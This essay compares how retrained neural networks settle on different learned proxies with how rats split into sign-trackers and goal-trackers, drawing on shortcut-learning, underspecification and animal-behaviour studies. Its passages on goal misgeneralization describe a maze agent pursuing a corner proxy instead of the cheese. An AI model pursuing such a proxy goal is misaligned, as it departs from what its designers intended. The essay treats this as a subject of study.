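# Seed-to-seed variation in learned proxies compared with sign-tracking and goal-tracking in rats

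## What is being compared in rats and in retrained networks

When a cue regularly comes just before food, some animals approach and handle the cue, which is called sign-tracking, while others go to where the food will arrive, which is called goal-tracking. Psychologists have studied this difference most closely in laboratory rats. Machine-learning researchers have found something that looks similar in artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn a task by adjusting many numerical weights until their answers score well. Two networks can be trained on the same task with the same data and settings, differing only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They may score equally well and still rely on different features of the task.

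Some earlier papers have treated such networks as individuals. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) proposes training several copies of one network from different starting weights to model how people differ. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) used methods from brain research to compare networks that differed only in their seed. Whether such networks resemble individual rats in more than name depends on what happens in each kind of experiment.

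### One trial with a rat

Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012) describe the standard trial in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*. A rat sits in a small chamber with a food cup in the middle of one wall and a slot for a retractable lever beside it. The lever slides into the chamber and a light behind it comes on. After eight seconds the lever withdraws, the light goes out, and a banana-flavoured pellet drops into the cup. The pellet drops at the same time whatever the rat does. Psychologists call this a Pavlovian procedure, as opposed to an instrumental one, in which the animal must act to earn the reward.

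The next trial follows 30 to 150 seconds later. Each session has 25 trials, and the rat gets one session a day for five days. Before training, the rat spends a session or two collecting pellets from the cup with the lever retracted, so it already knows where food comes from when it first sees the lever. The procedure has hardly changed since. In *Chemogenetic Inhibition of Lateral Hypothalamus Inputs to the Paraventricular Thalamus Reduces Goal-Tracking*, Iglesias, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) used the same eight-second lever and 25 trials, but over seven days.

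The experimenter is interested in where the rat goes during the eight seconds. A sign-tracker goes to the lever and sniffs, presses or nibbles it. A goal-tracker puts its head into the cup, which is still empty. Some rats do both, and researchers call them intermediates. Meyer and colleagues pooled records of 1,878 rats and devised an approach index to classify them. The index averages three comparisons between lever and cup: how many times the rat contacts each, on what share of trials it visits each, and how soon it gets there. It runs from -1 for a rat that only goal-tracks to +1 for a rat that only sign-tracks.

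Researchers usually explain sign-tracking by incentive salience, which makes a reward cue attractive and wanted in itself, beyond the information it gives. On this account, both kinds of rat learn that the lever predicts food, but only sign-trackers also come to find the lever worth approaching.

### One task for a network

The simplest counterpart is a task with brackets. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to label strings of opening and closing brackets "true" or "false". Two rules could produce the right answers. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires the brackets to pair properly, so that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point from left to right. In symbols, let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening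 and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Counting requires o(n) = c(n), and nesting also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

The string `(())()` satisfies both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and `(()` satisfies neither. The string `())(` satisfies only the counting rule, because it has two brackets of each kind but its first three symbols include more closing brackets than opening ones. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of the training data. Half of their million training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could get every answer right with either rule, and its score would not show which. They then tested each trained network on a thousand strings like `())(`, where answering "true" matches the counting rule and answering "false" matches the nesting rule.

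A training run is one complete training of a network from one seed. The seed fixes things like the initial weights and the order of the examples. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions instead of from correct answers, the seed also fixes the random moves the program makes to explore. A retrained network comes from a new run of the same procedure, so it corresponds to a second rat rather than to the first rat tested again.

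In-distribution test cases come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution cases differ from it in some relevant way. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the usual practice of setting aside a random part of the data for testing yields only in-distribution cases, and that researchers cannot use these to tell apart two rules that agree throughout the data. Telling them apart requires a conflict test, which separates two cues that always agreed in training to show which one the learner follows.

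Such a test can include more than two cues. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures in which, for example, colour, shape and size all indicated the same answer, then tested them on mismatched pictures. Suppose there are three colours, three shapes and three sizes, and the test covers all 27 combinations. A network that relies only on colour will score 100 per cent when colour determines the correct answer, but one third, the same as guessing, when shape or size does. The test therefore measures how completely a network relies on a cue as well as which cue it relies on most.

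A proxy is a feature that correlated with reward or the right answer in training and that the network relies on instead of what its designer intended. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the example of a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that learns to go to the corner collects nearly as much reward as one that learns to go to the cheese. They call a maze "non-distinguishing" if every best way of reaching the corner is also a best way of reaching the cheese, and "distinguishing" if at least one is not. A conflict test is a set of distinguishing mazes.

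### Equal reward, different behaviour

In both experiments, reward does not distinguish the learners being compared. A sign-tracker and a goal-tracker each receive all 25 pellets in a session. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026) stress in their review of the field, *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, that both kinds of rat learn about equally well that the lever predicts food. In the bracket task, the counting network and the nesting network both get perfect scores.

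In networks, this condition is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on fresh in-distribution data. Something other than the training data and objective must then determine which one a run arrives at. The paper compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 is satisfied by 3 and 7 as well as by 5 and 5. A related term in statistics is the Rashomon set, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains as the collection of models within a small tolerance of the best achievable score.

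D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour the wrong feature outright. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs on which doctors have already marked suspicious spots in ink. The ink carries real information about the diagnosis, so the highest-scoring network must use it, and one would expect every retrained network to share the fault. Such faults have no counterpart in the sign-tracking experiments. The comparison with rats concerns only cases where networks could score equally well using different features, and different training runs do produce networks that use different ones. The first condition does not guarantee the second, because two cues can predict the answer equally well while one is much easier for a given network to learn. Every seed might then lead to the same proxy, leaving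 no individual differences to compare.

"Equal reward" also covers two different arrangements. The rat gets its pellet whatever it does, so the pellets never correct either response. A network's score depends entirely on its answers, and training corrects each wrong one and keeps adjusting the weights until some rule fits. The rewards are exactly equal for the brackets, where no training string separates the rules, but they may be only approximately equal in the cheese mazes, where a few training levels may have the cheese away from the corner. If such levels make up a fraction α of training, and the reward on any level lies between 0 and 1, then a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most α on average. If α is one in a thousand, training may well stop before that loss has any effect.

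The two cases also differ in when an individual's preference becomes visible. The lever and the food cup are in different places, so every ordinary training trial also tests which one a rat prefers, and an observer can watch that preference form from day to day. A network's preference stays hidden while the cues agree, so someone has to think of a case that separates them to reveal it.

### The trouble with matching "sign" and "goal"

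Sign-tracking and goal-tracking do not always correspond to learning a proxy and learning what the designer wanted. A goal-tracking rat heads for the food, whereas a network may be choosing between two cues, neither of which is the designer's goal. The correspondence seems to hold in the cheese maze, with the corner as the sign and the cheese as the goal. It fails in the bracket task, because counting and nesting are both properties of a string and neither is a place where reward arrives. It also fails for the maze agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), which were trained to reach a yellow line. An agent might recognise the line by its shape, or by the red or the green component of its colour, and a designer who simply wanted the agent to find the line would be unlikely to call any of these the goal.

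"Goal" has two meanings here. In the rat experiments it is the location of the food. In machine learning it is the designer's intention, and Geirhos and colleagues note that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". The experimenter who lowers the lever has no intended response in mind, so neither sign-trackers nor goal-trackers are making a mistake. Rats can follow a proxy in the strict sense, but only in an experiment that has an intended cue. Geirhos and colleagues retell a laboratory story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. The researchers had intended colour to be the cue, and they found the substitute by controlling for smell, which was effectively a conflict test.

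The two cases look more alike if the lever and the cup are seen as two objects that both go with food, with rats differing in which one draws them. During the eight seconds, neither gives food, so a goal-tracker gains nothing by visiting the cup. Heck and colleagues write of each kind of rat attending to its "preferred cue", and *Beyond dopamine* (2026), a review of the brain chemistry involved, likewise treats the food cup as the goal-tracker's preferred target. Meyer and colleagues add that in the wild a cue for food is mostly found where the food is, so an animal that approaches the cue also reaches the food. The chamber separates the cue from the food, much as `())(` separates two properties that ordinarily agree.

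This only partly fixes the comparison, because the rat has eaten from the cup and never from the lever, and nothing in the bracket task corresponds to that. So it seems safer to compare how preferences are distributed among equally rewarded learners than to look for the network that is "the sign-tracker".

### Five questions for the comparison

Individuals may fall into distinct types or vary along a continuum. A distribution with two separate peaks (bimodal) suggests two types, while a single broad hump suggests differences of degree. Specialists disagree about the rats. Meyer and colleagues describe distinct subpopulations, though they concede that their cut-offs of -0.5 and +0.5 on the approach index are somewhat arbitrary. *When cues take the wheel* (2026), a review of cue-driven disorders, argues for a continuum. In both rats and networks, the measuring scale can produce peaks by pushing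 mild preferences out to the ends. A rat that visits only the lever gets the top score for its share of contacts whether it touches the lever once per trial or twenty times. Similarly, a network with a slight internal leaning towards counting might answer "true" to every conflict string.

Checking whether a difference between rats lasts means testing the same animals again after days or weeks. A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, so its preference lasts trivially, and a more useful test is whether the preference would survive further training.

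A preference that shows up in only one test may be a quirk of that test. If sign-tracking reflects incentive salience, a rat that approaches the lever should also work to see it. Experimenters check this by letting the rat poke its nose into a port that brings the lever back for a few seconds, with no food to follow. The counterpart for networks is a second conflict test built from different materials.

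**Does it come from inheritance, experience or chance?** Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest, loosely, that a network's initial weights could stand for genes and its training levels for environment. An experimenter can vary these separately, as Li and colleagues did by crossing five seeds for the initial weights with three for the order of the data. But initial weights are drawn at random for each network rather than inherited, so they are an imperfect stand-in for genes. For rats, *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019) notes that features of the cue and the food also affect which response develops, and that how these combine with an animal's innate tendency is an open question.

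**Can individual outcomes be predicted?** We might know that about a third of a batch will develop a particular tendency without knowing which individuals will. A prediction might be made before training, from a rat's breeding or a network's seed, or during the early stages of training. For a network, it might also be made by inspecting the finished weights before anyone has run a conflict test. Earlier predictions would be more useful but presumably harder to make.

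## Experiments with outbred rats

Suppliers breed outbred rats to preserve genetic variety, so the animals in a shipment differ in their genes. The 1,878 rats that Meyer and colleagues pooled were outbred Sprague-Dawley males. Six experimenters in one Michigan laboratory put them through the five-session lever procedure between 2004 and 2010. By the end of training, 657 rats (35 per cent) counted as sign-trackers, 571 (30 per cent) as goal-trackers and 650 (35 per cent) as intermediates.

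Sign-tracking and goal-tracking are both learned. Fifty-one rats that received the lever and the pellets unpaired acquired neither response. Goal-tracking is also tied to the lever, since over the five days goal-trackers visited the cup increasingly often while the lever was out and less often between trials.

### The approach index and its cut-offs

For a single session, let L be the number of lever presses and C the number of cup entries while the lever is out. Let p(L) and p(C) be the shares of trials with at least one press or one entry, and t(L) and t(C) the average number of seconds before the first press or entry. The index has three components:

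- response bias = (L − C) / (L + C)
- probability difference = p(L) − p(C)
- latency score = (t(C) − t(L)) / 8

The 8 is the number of seconds the lever stays out. A rat's score for a session is the mean of the three components, and its final approach index is the mean of its scores for sessions 4 and 5.

For example, a rat might press the lever 60 times and enter the cup 20 times. It presses on 0.9 of trials and enters the cup on 0.5 of them, reaching the lever after 1 second on average and the cup after 5. Its response bias is 40/80 = 0.5, its probability difference is 0.4 and its latency score is 4/8 = 0.5, so its index is 1.4/3, or about 0.47. If it behaves the same way in both final sessions, it is an intermediate under Meyer and colleagues' cut-off of 0.5. Campus, Covelo and colleagues (2019), in *The paraventricular thalamus is a critical mediator of top-down control*, used a cut-off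 of 0.3, which makes the same rat a sign-tracker.

Meyer and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.5 after examining the behaviour of 370 rats trial by trial. Rats scoring above 0.5 or below -0.5 made only one of the two responses on more than half of their trials, while rats between the cut-offs made both responses on most trials. The choice is sensible, though behaviour does not change abruptly at those scores. Godin and Huppé-Gourgues (2025), in *Behavior classification*, found cut-offs of 0.3, 0.33, 0.4 and 0.5 in common use. One team had used -0.53 and 0.59, and another had taken the top and bottom 30 per cent of its rats. Laboratories also differ in whether they average the last two days of training or use only the last.

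Godin and Huppé-Gourgues propose deriving the cut-offs from each sample. They fitted two methods to 189 Long-Evans rats from various colonies and checked them on 34 more from a single colony. One method, k-means clustering, sorts the scores into three groups, keeping each score as close as possible to its group's centre. The other smooths the scores into a curve and puts the cut-offs where the curve is steepest. They prefer the curve method, particularly for small samples.

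This makes a rat's label depend partly on which other rats were in the experiment. Meyer and colleagues had devised a fixed index to avoid that problem. Earlier studies had ranked each batch by lever presses and cut it into thirds, so they would have labelled a third of the rats "goal-trackers" even in a batch made up entirely of sign-trackers. Neither method can show that types exist, since k-means will return three groups from a perfectly even spread of scores if it is set to find three.

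### Two types or a continuum

Meyer and colleagues based their claim of distinct subpopulations on two peaks in the scores, which appeared by the fourth and fifth days. If scores were spread evenly from -1 to +1, half the rats would fall between the cut-offs, but only 35 per cent did. On average, sign-trackers and goal-trackers made only their preferred response on more than 80 per cent of trials. The correlation across rats between lever presses and cup entries also became more negative with training, going from -0.18 on the first day to -0.58 on the fifth.

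There are reasons to discount the peaks somewhat. In two of the index's components, response bias and probability difference, the scale itself pushes scores towards the extremes. The latency score, whose scale does not have this effect, has a different distribution. Godin and Huppé-Gourgues suspect that the repetitive laboratory routine exaggerates extreme scores, which may turn a distribution with one peak into one with two. They also note that the 1,878 rats came from more than one supplier. Since some suppliers' rats lean towards the lever and others' towards the cup, pooling them could make the two peaks more distinct.

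In some samples, the distribution of scores has no dip between sign-trackers and goal-trackers. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 48 Long-Evans rats and found a broad spread of scores with a median of -0.466. Every rat goal-tracked to some degree, and none came close to sign-tracking exclusively. For some analyses they split the group at the median, so some of their "sign-trackers" would have been classed as intermediates or goal-trackers in other studies. The possible reasons they suggest for the difference include the breed of rat, the use of liquid sucrose instead of pellets, and a tone that sounded as the sucrose arrived and may have drawn attention to the cup. Honey, Dwyer and Iliescu (2020), in *Individual variation in the vigor and form of Pavlovian conditioned responses*, likewise describe the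 variation as "relatively continuous in nature", though very stable from one day to the next.

Newer samples have not settled whether rats fall into distinct types. *Individual Variation in Intrinsic Neuronal Properties* (2025) applied the 0.5 cut-off to 31 rats and found 10 sign-trackers, 7 goal-trackers and 14 intermediates, almost half the sample. *Probing the habitual and compulsive-like basis of (dys)functional checking* (2026), however, reports "clear subpopulations" after 17 sessions of 30 trials each. In that experiment, the food arrived on the opposite side of the chamber from the lever. This made it harder for a rat to visit both in the ten seconds available, which may have helped to separate the groups.

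Some of the difficulty in classifying rats arises because the equipment misses light contact with the lever. For *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization*, Townsend and Smith (2025) filmed 40 Long-Evans rats with a lever that registered a press only if the rat pushed with at least 25 grams of force. An observer who did not know the rats' index scores classified each rat's behaviour second by second in ten trials of a session. Most rats with intermediate scores engaged with the lever and paid little attention to the cup. Some sniffed or touched the lever too lightly to register, and others bit and grabbed it without moving it much. One rat hardly ever pressed the lever and never entered the cup, so it appeared from the automatic record to have learned nothing, but the film showed it turning to the lever, sniffing it and lightly touching it. Townsend and Smith recommend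 calling a rat a sign-tracker if it directs at least 75 per cent of its behaviour at the cue.

This doesn't mean that intermediates are generally mislabelled sign-trackers. Townsend and Smith deliberately used conditions that favour sign-tracking, such as restricted food and single housing, and many of Meyer and colleagues' intermediates really did go to both lever and cup within a trial. The films do show that rats with the same label can behave quite differently. Rats that sniffed the lever also tended to touch it lightly and turn towards it, while biting and grabbing were only weakly correlated and were less common in the gentler rats. Townsend and Smith think there may be two styles of sign-tracking, but a study of 40 rats can at most suggest this.

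So the two peaks appear only under some conditions. A better test would use animals from a single colony and a measure without a ceiling, such as the time a rat spends near each object.

### How the preference forms and how long it lasts

On the first day of training, most rats in the Michigan sample favored the food cup, probably because they had just spent a day or two eating from it. Sign-trackers therefore move away from an initial habit. Morrison and colleagues saw this in their own rats, where the sign-trackers' average index rose over seven days while the goal-trackers' stayed low.

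A rat keeps its preference while conditions stay the same. Meyer and colleagues report that the three groups remained distinct over as many as 22 days of training, and that sign-tracking persisted after six weeks without training, though the six-week result comes from unpublished data. Experimenters have also changed the conditions, either by devaluing the reward or by altering what the lever predicts.

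Morrison and colleagues gave half their rats sucrose, the reward, in their home cages and then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other half received the same injection and the same access to sucrose, but on different days. The first group developed a strong aversion to sucrose, and many of them later refused it altogether. All the rats then went back to the chamber for a session in which the lever appeared but no sucrose followed, so they could not learn there that the lever now predicted something unpleasant.

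If a rat approaches the lever because it expects sucrose, the aversion should make it approach less. But lever pressing in the averse group rose slightly, while visits to the cup tended to fall. The sign-trackers behaved much as before. Nearly all of the change came from the goal-trackers, and the more strongly a rat had goal-tracked before, the more its behaviour shifted.

Townsend and Smith cite several experiments since 2018 in which sign-tracking did decline, because the rats became ill in the training chamber. The sign-trackers' indifference in the original experiment seems to have come partly from where they had learned the aversion. It therefore remains unclear how much sign-tracking depends on the food's value.

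Iliescu, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *The Nature of Phenotypic Variation in Pavlovian Conditioning*, changed what the levers predicted. In the first experiment, 16 rats had two levers, one followed by food and the other by nothing, and after 12 days the levers swapped roles. In the second, each of 32 rats received the same reward after both levers, either pellets or sucrose, and after 12 days was switched to the other reward. The table gives the correlations across rats between consecutive two-day blocks. A high value means that each rat kept its place relative to the others.

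| Change | Response | Last two blocks before the change | Last block before and first block after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levers exchange roles | Lever presses | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Levers exchange roles | Cup entries | 0.93 | -0.24 |
| Reward switches | Lever presses | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Reward switches | Cup entries | 0.80 | 0.06 |

In both sign-trackers and goal-trackers, cup visits followed the new arrangement at once, but lever pressing hardly changed in the first two days. Iliescu and colleagues conclude that the properties of the two responses are "in the behavior" and not "in the rat". On their account, every rat has two ways of learning. One links the lever to the food and drives visits to the cup, and the other links the lever directly to a response and drives pressing. Rats differ in how much weight each has. Computational accounts of sign-tracking often start from a similar division.

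This conclusion seems to conflict with one of Morrison and colleagues' findings. Their sign-trackers kept visiting the cup after the sucrose had become repellent, so their cup visits may have differed in kind from a goal-tracker's. Morrison and colleagues suggest that for these rats the cup had itself become attractive, like the lever. The conflict may be only apparent, because the experiments differ in many ways. For example, only Iliescu and colleagues' rats had direct experience with the new conditions, which lasted two days.

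Over the 12 days after the levers exchanged roles, sign-trackers gradually switched from pressing the old lever to pressing the new one. They had learned which lever to press, but they were still pressing levers. Similarly, if further training makes a network switch from one colour to another, it has changed its answer but still uses colour as its cue.

Townsend and Smith found something similar when pressing the lever cancelled the rats' food. For 20 of their rats, any press during a trial now cancelled that trial's pellet, while the other 20 stopped receiving pellets altogether. Lever presses declined over five sessions to much the same extent in both groups, so press counts alone would have suggested that both had given up sign-tracking. Film showed that the rats that no longer received food lost interest in the lever, whereas most of those that lost food by pressing stayed with it for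 at least 80 per cent of the observed time. These rats replaced much of their biting and grabbing with sniffing and light touches, which let them keep sign-tracking while losing fewer pellets.

A preference that lasts for weeks may still depend on current brain activity. Campus and colleagues gave rats engineered receptors in a pathway from the prefrontal cortex to the thalamus, so that a drug could excite or quiet it. Exciting the pathway lowered the approach index of sign-trackers, and quieting it raised the index of goal-trackers. The drug had no such effect in rats without the receptors. The rats had formed their preferences weeks earlier, so the treatment altered the expression of an established habit.

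### Whether sign-tracking is a general trait

Meyer and colleagues regard sign-tracking as one symptom of a wider tendency to give reward cues incentive salience. In two data sets, the approach index correlated at 0.62 and 0.64 with how much the rats worked to see the lever when no food followed, so it accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation between rats in this measure. Sorting the rats into thirds by number of lever presses gave a weaker correlation of 0.53 in the first data set.

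That is good evidence that the index measures more than a habit of pressing, since the rats had to learn a new action, poking a port with their noses. But the lever was the same and had predicted the same food, so the result doesn't show whether the preference carries over to another cue or reward.

Patitucci, Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats*, tested this with 32 rats and two levers. One lever signalled food pellets and the other sucrose, both delivered to the same cup. Rats that leaned towards sign-tracking on a given lever in one two-day block nearly always did so on that lever in the next. But a rat's sign-tracking on the pellet lever did not predict its sign-tracking on the sucrose lever, and a statistical test favoured independence over a relation by a factor of between three and five.

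The levers were not the cause, because Iliescu and colleagues found strong correlations between rats' behaviour on two levers when both led to the same reward. Patitucci and colleagues propose that the difference depends on how much a rat likes a particular food. In a second experiment, they judged liking from how the rats licked sucrose, and rats that liked it more tended to goal-track more. On this view, "sign-tracker" describes a rat's relation to a particular food. This is a strong argument against a trait that appears everywhere, but a factor of three to five is only moderate support for complete independence, and 32 rats is a small sample.

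The situation can also eliminate the variation. Meyer and colleagues note that if the cue is a tone, which a rat cannot easily approach, every rat goal-tracks, including those that would have sign-tracked to a lever. They take this to mean that a trait may be present without being expressed. This is reasonable, but it makes claims about the trait harder to refute.

Much of the interest in sign-tracking comes from addiction research, where scientists hope that a rat's response to a food cue will reveal its susceptibility to drug cues. Several studies of Sprague-Dawley rats had supported this idea. In *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits*, King, Tripi and colleagues (2021) looked for the link in a far larger sample of about 2,700 "heterogeneous stock" rats. These rats descend from a cross of eight inbred strains and are unusually diverse genetically. Several of the researchers,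 including Meyer, had taken part in the earlier work.

At the University at Buffalo, 1,528 rats went through the lever procedure and then received four injections of cocaine on one type of floor (grid or holes) and four of saline on the other. Afterwards the rats spent more time on the cocaine floor than before, but the size of the change did not correlate with their approach index. Earlier work with Sprague-Dawley rats had found such a preference only in sign-trackers. At the University of Michigan, another 1,188 rats received cocaine in a particular box on five days. When they returned to the box without the drug, they moved about more than they had at first, but the approach index did not predict the size of the increase.

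In the test of working for the cue, the same index did predict how many times the Buffalo rats pressed the lever each time they earned a presentation of it. It accounted for 38 per cent of the variation among males and 48 per cent among females. A faulty index or too few animals is therefore unlikely to explain the null results for cocaine.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that some rats are more responsive to every reward cue. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim in Meyer and colleagues' definition, which covers only discrete cues with a definite location. A lever fits that definition because a rat can walk up to it and bite it, whereas a floor or a box surrounds the animal. King and colleagues also acknowledge that the traits may go together in other breeds, and they advise against applying results from one kind of rat to another.

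### Where the differences come from

The first evidence that genes affect whether rats sign-track or goal-track came from two lines bred for a different trait. Over many generations, researchers had selected one line for high activity in an unfamiliar place and the other for low activity. The active line sign-tracked and the inactive line goal-tracked. The lines also differed in other tests of how attractive they found reward cues, even when they had never been through the lever procedure. In ordinary outbred rats, however, activity and sign-tracking are unrelated, so one trait is unlikely to cause the other. Meyer and colleagues infer that the two traits share at most some of their genes.

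Sign-tracking and goal-tracking also vary with the rats' supplier. Fitzpatrick, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2013), in *Variation in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Behavior*, compared 442 Sprague-Dawley rats from Harlan with 115 from Charles River. The Harlan rats tended towards sign-tracking and the Charles River rats towards goal-tracking. Colonies belonging to the same company also differed, including two Charles River colonies in the same Michigan town whose rats had made the same journey by truck. DNA from 66 of the Harlan rats showed that the company's colonies had become genetically distinct, and the colony whose behaviour stood out was also the genetic outlier. Fitzpatrick and colleagues could not rule out upbringing as a cause, since each colony has its own staff and rats are sensitive to who handles them.

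Meyer and colleagues cite experiments showing that upbringing also has an effect. Hardship before weaning and isolation after weaning both raised the proportion of sign-trackers, while a stimulating environment after weaning made goal-tracking more likely.

King and colleagues found that females sign-tracked more than males in both of their large groups, although each sex included plenty of sign-trackers, goal-trackers and intermediates. Females also performed their preferred response more quickly and vigorously. Meyer and colleagues' proportions of 35, 35 and 30 per cent describe males only. Townsend and Smith still list sex differences as a point of disagreement in the literature.

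Genome-wide studies give a rough estimate of how much genes contribute to a trait by calculating what share of its variation hundreds of thousands of common DNA variants jointly explain. Gileta, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic characterization of outbred Sprague Dawley rats*, did this for 4,061 males and confirmed the contrast between suppliers. Harlan and Charles River rats, sold under the same name, differ genetically more than twice as much as the major human lineages do by the same measure. Within each company's rats, the variants explained little of the variation in behaviour, about 4 to 11 per cent for Harlan and 4 to 21 per cent for Charles River, depending on the measure of approach. The team also analysed seven subgroups of genetically similar rats separately and found six places in the genome with a significant link to behaviour, none of which recurred in a second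 subgroup.

*Genome-wide association study in a rat model of temperament* (2023) gives a similar figure for descendants of a cross between the active and inactive lines. Common variants explained about 80 per cent of the variation in activity but only 13 per cent of that in the approach index. The standard error of the latter estimate was nearly as large as the estimate itself, so the true value could be anywhere from zero to about a third.

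The influence of genes could be larger than these percentages, because the method misses rare variants and ignores average differences between suppliers. Even so, most of the variation among rats from one supplier has no known genetic cause. Some of it must be measurement error, and some must come from upbringing or from how much a rat likes the food. Some may also come from chance events in each rat's development, which would be the closest equivalent to a random seed. Experiments with outbred rats cannot measure how much comes from chance, because any two outbred rats also differ in their genes.

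## Experiments with genetically identical animals

Outbred rats differ in their genes and early lives, so two rats' approach indices may differ for reasons that have no counterpart in retrained networks. Upbringing is particularly hard to allow for because its effects can depend on later events. In *Sex-dependent impact of early-life stress and adult immobilization*, stress in infancy did not change sign-tracking by itself, but it reduced sign-tracking in female rats that were also stressed by immobilisation as adults.

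Genetically identical animals raised alike are a closer match for a batch of retrained networks. Their shared genome corresponds roughly to the architecture and learning rule, and their shared surroundings to the source of data. If the animals still differ, the likely causes are small differences in experience and chance events as the body and brain form, which biologists call developmental noise. A network's random initial weights resemble developmental noise, while the order of its data and its exploratory moves resemble differences in experience. These two causes are much harder to separate in animals than in networks.

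### Sign-tracking in near-identical mice

At least one experiment has used the lever procedure with genetically identical animals, though for another purpose. In *Compromised NMDA/Glutamate Receptor Expression in Dopaminergic Neurons Impairs Instrumental Learning*, James, Pennington and colleagues (2015) tested whether sign-tracking depends on NMDA receptors in the brain cells that release dopamine. They trained 63 male mice, 31 of which lacked the receptors in those cells, for 15 daily sessions. In each session a lever came out 15 times for 20 seconds, and two food pellets arrived as it withdrew. Losing the receptors had no detectable effect on sign-tracking or goal-tracking.

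James and colleagues still found both types among the mice. They scored the animals with an index like the one for rats and split them at zero, which gave 11 sign-trackers and 52 goal-trackers. Most mice began by visiting the food cup, as the Michigan rats had. Some then switched to the lever and eventually pressed it several hundred times a session. As in rats, the sign-trackers worked harder than the goal-trackers to see the lever when no food followed.

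James and colleagues describe mice with the same version of the engineered genes as isogenic, meaning genetically identical. They therefore attribute the split to unmeasured features of the environment or to other factors that mice do not inherit. This is the most direct evidence that the division between lever and cup can arise without genetic differences. However, the mice came from crosses between engineered lines that carried DNA from more than one strain, so a little genetic variation may have remained. The experiment also ended the day after the last training session, so nobody knows how long these preferences would have lasted.

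Genes affect sign-tracking in mice. Dickson, McNaughton and colleagues (2015), in *Sex and strain influence attribution of incentive salience to reward cues*, compared five inbred strains and estimated the heritability of sign-tracking and goal-tracking at 0.32 to 0.41. As in rats, most of the variation comes from something other than genes.

### Mice that share an enclosure

Watching genetically identical animals become different can help find that source. Freund and colleagues (2013) kept 40 inbred female mice together for three months in a large enclosure with several levels. Their paper appears with annotations in Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd*. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. The team used "roaming entropy" to measure how widely each mouse ranged. If p(i) is the probability of finding the mouse at antenna i, the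 entropy is the sum of −p(i) log p(i) over all the antennas. It ranges from zero for a mouse that never leaves one antenna to a maximum for a mouse that divides its time evenly among all 20, regardless of how much it runs.

The team added up each mouse's roaming entropy over four successive 24-day periods, and the variance of this running total grew 22-fold from the first period to the last. This figure exaggerates the divergence. If every mouse had kept its initial level, the totals would have ended up four times as far apart, and the variance, which depends on the square of the distance, would have grown 16-fold. For a 22-fold increase, the standard deviation between mice, averaged over the four periods, need only have been about 17 per cent larger than in the first. A better sign of real change is that a mouse's initial level did not reliably predict how fast its total rose afterwards,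 as it would have if the early differences had persisted.

*Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* followed 38 female mice for 12 weeks. It compared their average roaming in separate three-week blocks, which avoids the problem of the running total, and the variation between mice still increased. Fifteen mice kept roaming widely and 15 narrowed their range. The experimenters left out the other eight, which fit neither group, to sharpen the contrast, so the two groups are not evidence for two natural types.

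To explain why the mice diverged, the review *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* points to the "non-shared environment", the part of an animal's surroundings that depends on its own actions. A mouse that explores the upper levels effectively lives in a different place from one that stays near the nest. Freund and colleagues also list causes that precede any exploring, including random variation in gene activity, position in the womb and a few new mutations. Maternal care is another cause. In *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring*, inbred mice whose mothers cared for them differently also behaved differently, even though experimenters had not interfered with the care.

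These causes can also influence one another. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* proposes that small initial differences grow because behaviour changes the brain and the changed brain alters behaviour. If so, an accident of development and a difference in experience may be two stages of one process. Mice in a group can also push each other into different roles. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* reports a similar divergence in a colony named Souris City and attributes it to social life.

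The enclosure experiment therefore shows that nearly identical animals can become less alike in nominally the same place, but not how much of this is due to chance in development. The animals' nearest counterpart in machine learning is a reinforcement learning agent, whose actions determine what data it receives next. A network that labels a fixed set of examples has no such influence over its data.

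### Clonal fish isolated from birth

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, housed Amazon mollies separately. The Amazon molly is an all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother. From each brood, they took 12 newborns and moved four into separate compartments at birth, four after a week together, and four after 28 days together. At seven weeks of age, each fish swam alone in a round arena for five minutes while a camera tracked how far it went. Each fish took this test four times, two days apart.

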